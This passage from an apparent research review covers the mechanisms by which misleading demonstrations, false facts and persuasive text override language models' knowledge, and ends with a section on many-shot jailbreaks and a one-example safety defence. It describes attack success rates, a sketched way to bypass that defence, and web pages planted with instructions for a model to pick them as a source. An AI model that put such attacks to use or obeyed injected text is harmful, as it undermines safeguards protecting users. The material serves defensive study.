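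The reading from the middle layers is weak evidence for the first half of that claim. Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a layer that favoured the word "dog" for every description would also have scored 100%. With balanced labels, the model's middle layers scored equally high and its upper layers only 49%, so the high score may be little evidence that the model recognised the dog.

Patching gives better evidence for the second half. In Pythia 1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs at layers 7, 10 and 11 with those from a matching prompt that had balanced labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% it had with balanced labels. Sets of three layers recovered only 18% of the gap on average, so the choice of layers mattered. The effect was spread across more layers in Llama 3.2 1B, where Liu had to patch five to recover 89%.

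Patching a correct signal into four of Pythia's 128 heads recovered 88% of the gap. But switching off the heads that most strongly promoted "cat" lowered accuracy with balanced labels and did not reduce the override, perhaps because other heads made up for the loss. Finetuning that weakens only the heads that most strongly promote the wrong answer could fail in the same way.

### Conflicts between demonstrations

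In the experiments above, the demonstrations contradict what the model knows. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) instead studies demonstrations that contradict one another, on tasks where prior knowledge is no help. One task uses invented words. In the other, an unknown symbol stands for an arithmetic operation. For example, the model might see "4 ? 2 = 6", "5 ? 3 = 8" and "3 ? 6 = 18". The first two examples imply addition, while the third, which has been corrupted, implies multiplication.

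The researchers tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and the harm persisted even when the other seven demonstrations were correct. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3 4B used the corrupted operation 81% of the time, so most of these errors came from following the corrupted demonstration rather than from general confusion.

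Jiao and colleagues propose that the network first represents both the correct and the corrupted operation, then fails to settle on the one with more support. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, and could detect both operations in the early and middle layers. When they used the logit lens, a strong preference for either operation appeared only in the late layers.

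Both kinds of reading are correlational, so the researchers also switched off the attention heads they associated with each phase. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend heavily to certain positions in the prompt and react strongly to corruption there. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, shift their support toward the corrupted rule. On the arithmetic task, switching off up to ten heads improved accuracy relative to the unmodified model by as much as 11.1% for vulnerability heads and 10.3% for susceptible heads. Many of the gains were much smaller, and all those for Qwen3 4B were about 1% to 2%. Switching off random heads made every model worse.

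In Qwen3 4B, the arithmetic and invented-word tasks shared 10 of their top 20 late (susceptible) heads but only 4 of their top 20 early (vulnerability) heads. If this pattern holds more widely, finetuning that changes how late layers resolve a conflict may transfer better to new formats than finetuning that changes how early layers process a particular prompt, but no one has tested this.

Li and colleagues looked for late components using their benchmark of false rules, such as the made-up law of mechanics, which is closer to override. In the base version of Qwen3 4B, they found MLP neurons that favoured the false answer and became more active when the prompt contained demonstrations. The highest-ranked ones were in the last three of the 36 layers. They replaced the activations of 50 of these neurons with those from a prompt without demonstrations. This raised the score of the true answer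 relative to the false one by only 0.069, which multiplies the odds between the two by about 1.07, so most of the demonstrations' influence must come through other parts of the network. The analysis covers the model before J-ICL training, so it cannot show what that training changed.

### The same circuit before and after instruction tuning

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on finetuning. The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They put a false fact in each prompt and counted how often the model repeated it instead of giving the true one.

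Each false claim appeared in a short and a long version. The short version was a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The long version was a passage that added invented support, such as a career in the NBA. The table shows how often the models followed the false claim.

| Model | Short: base / tuned | Long: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% / 26.3% | 98.3% / 95.4% |
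| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% / 22.0% | 100.0% / 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% / 36.9% | 99.7% / 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the models far more resistant to the single sentence but barely changed their response to the passage. Testing with only the single sentence would have given the false impression that the models were resistant in general.

#### What changed in the network

Pandere and colleagues asked whether tuning had "rewired" the network, so that different heads resolved the conflict, or "gated" it, so that the same heads resolved it with different strengths. They ranked the heads by how much a small change in each one's output would shift the model between the true and the false answer. Of the top ten heads, eight or nine were the same before and after tuning for the short prompts, and eight to ten for the long ones. The heads also mostly kept their roles, and only two or three per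 model switched between favouring the prompt and favouring the model's own knowledge.

The connections between components changed more. Of the 50 most important connections, 38 were the same in both versions of Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues classify all three models as gated, but Qwen's connections fall between their thresholds for preserved and rewired. Among the top 1,000 connections, the overlap dropped to between 35% and 47% of the combined set. The researchers could measure connections only on the short prompts.

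The researchers backed these correlational comparisons with interventions. Switching off the five heads that most favoured the prompt made the base models follow the false sentence 31 to 83 points less often. In the tuned models, the drop was 10 to 34 points, partly because they followed it less to begin with. Switching off random late heads had almost no effect on average. Amplifying the heads that favoured the prompt made even the tuned models follow the false sentence more often, which is strong evidence that tuning had weakened these heads' influence without removing it.

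#### Why the longer passage still worked

If the heads that draw on the prompt are still in place, a stronger signal can presumably overcome the reduction. This would explain why the tuned models resisted one false sentence but not a whole passage. Pandere and colleagues attribute the difference to credibility. They argue that tuning made the models discount unsupported contradictions but not claims that come with evidence.

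However, their prompts differ in more than credibility. The long version repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with a question and the start of an answer. The short version states the false answer once, then begins the same sentence again. Repetition or format could account for part of the difference in results. A fairer comparison would add a passage with the same length and layout as the long version that repeats the false answer without supporting it.

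This result may not apply to misleading demonstrations, for two further reasons. The prompts stated a false fact about the subject of the question, whereas demonstrations teach a pattern through other examples. The models had also received ordinary instruction tuning, not training on misleading prompts with fixed targets, which might change the network more deeply. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison on a model finetuned on misleading demonstrations and on its control. If amplifying the heads that favour the prompt brought back the false answers, the finetuning would only have weakened those heads' influence.

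### How persuasive text redirects attention

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced the influence of a persuasive passage through open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered factual multiple-choice questions, and the researchers examined cases where a passage arguing for a wrong option had changed a correct answer.

Much of the effect passed through a few heads in the middle layers. These "decision heads" copy whichever option they attend to, so a passage can change the answer by changing where they attend. Interventions confirmed this. In Llama 3, replacing only one head's attention pattern with its pattern from a prompt without the persuasive passage raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points on average. Replacing the head's entire output raised it by 47. Further patching showed that heads in earlier layers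 pick up keywords in the passage and mark the option it supports.

This mechanism may help explain why Pandere and colleagues' longer passages worked, since longer passages contain more keywords. The link is tentative because their questions had no listed options and the most important heads they found were in later layers.

Sun and colleagues then trained a small correction to the decision heads, leaving all other weights unchanged. The correction raised accuracy on new questions with persuasive passages by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model. The models kept at least 95% of their correct answers to questions without such passages. Similar corrections to random heads in the same layers had negligible effects.

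This correction is designed to act late, so the earlier heads still pick up the keywords but the decision heads no longer follow them. It might not work on a misleading prompt that acts through different heads. The researchers also tested a correction on web pages that contained an instruction to choose them as a source, but with a different training objective, so the results do not show whether one correction would work for both kinds of prompt.

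They suggest that finetuning on synthetic examples, as Wei and colleagues did to reduce sycophancy, may leave the underlying weakness in place. This is plausible, but they did not test it by examining the internals of a model trained that way.

### Many-shot attacks as a drift in activations

Chen and colleagues studied how the activations for one harmful request change as an attacker adds harmful demonstrations before it. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They plotted the request's activations along the two directions in which activations for ordinary harmful and harmless prompts varied most.

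With one demonstration, the request's activations lay among those of harmful prompts, which the models normally refuse. They moved steadily away with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and with 16 they lay among those of harmless prompts. This shift fits the gradual rise in attack success described earlier. The evidence is correlational, though, because the researchers did not change the activations directly to test whether the models would then comply.

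#### Demonstrations as implicit finetuning

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary form of finetuning. The weights do not change, but on this view reading a harmful demonstration alters the activations much as a training step on that demonstration would. For N demonstrations, they approximate the change in the request's activations Z as

ΔZ ≈ −(η / N) Σ ∇Z · ∇Lᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th harmful answer, and ∇Lᵢ describes how that loss depends on the weights. A training step moves the weights against ∇Lᵢ, and ∇Z converts this change into a change in activations. The number η sets the size of the step.

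The formula is less conclusive than the paper suggests. Its derivation assumes that the demonstrations act like a small training step, so it cannot prove that they do. The formula also divides by N, so if all the demonstrations have similar gradients and η stays fixed, 16 demonstrations move the activations no further than one does. To account for the observed drift, η would have to grow with the number of demonstrations, and the derivation does not explain why it would.

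#### One safety demonstration

If harmful demonstrations act like harmful training, a safe demonstration should have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues therefore add one fixed example after the user's request. In the example, someone asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant refuses. The table shows the success rate of attacks with 32 harmful demonstrations, using requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful tasks. MTSA and MUSE finetune a model to resist attacks that span several turns.

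| Model | No defence | MTSA | MUSE | One safety demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | not tested | not tested | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | not tested | not tested | 4.2% |

For both open models, the success rate stayed at or below these levels with up to 256 harmful demonstrations. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. On XSTest, Llama refused 9.2% of the harmless requests with the defence, 9.0% without it and 28.0% after MUSE training. These results show that adding one example can work better than some kinds of finetuning, but Chen and colleagues did not compare it with finetuning on many-shot attacks.

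Attacks on Llama succeeded 58.0% of the time when the example came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it came in the middle and 4.2% when it came at the end. The theory of implicit finetuning does not predict this effect of position, because under that theory the harmful and safe changes add together regardless of their order. Each token in these models draws only on earlier tokens, so an example placed after the request cannot change the activations on the request itself, only what the model computes afterwards, just before it answers.

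A simpler explanation is that models give extra weight to whatever comes last, as they did in the experiments by Liu and by Dai and Patel. If so, the safety demonstration overrides the attack's influence without removing it. An attacker who knew of the defence could try to exploit this, for example by telling the model to disregard anything that follows the request. Chen and colleagues leave tests against more adaptive attackers to future work.
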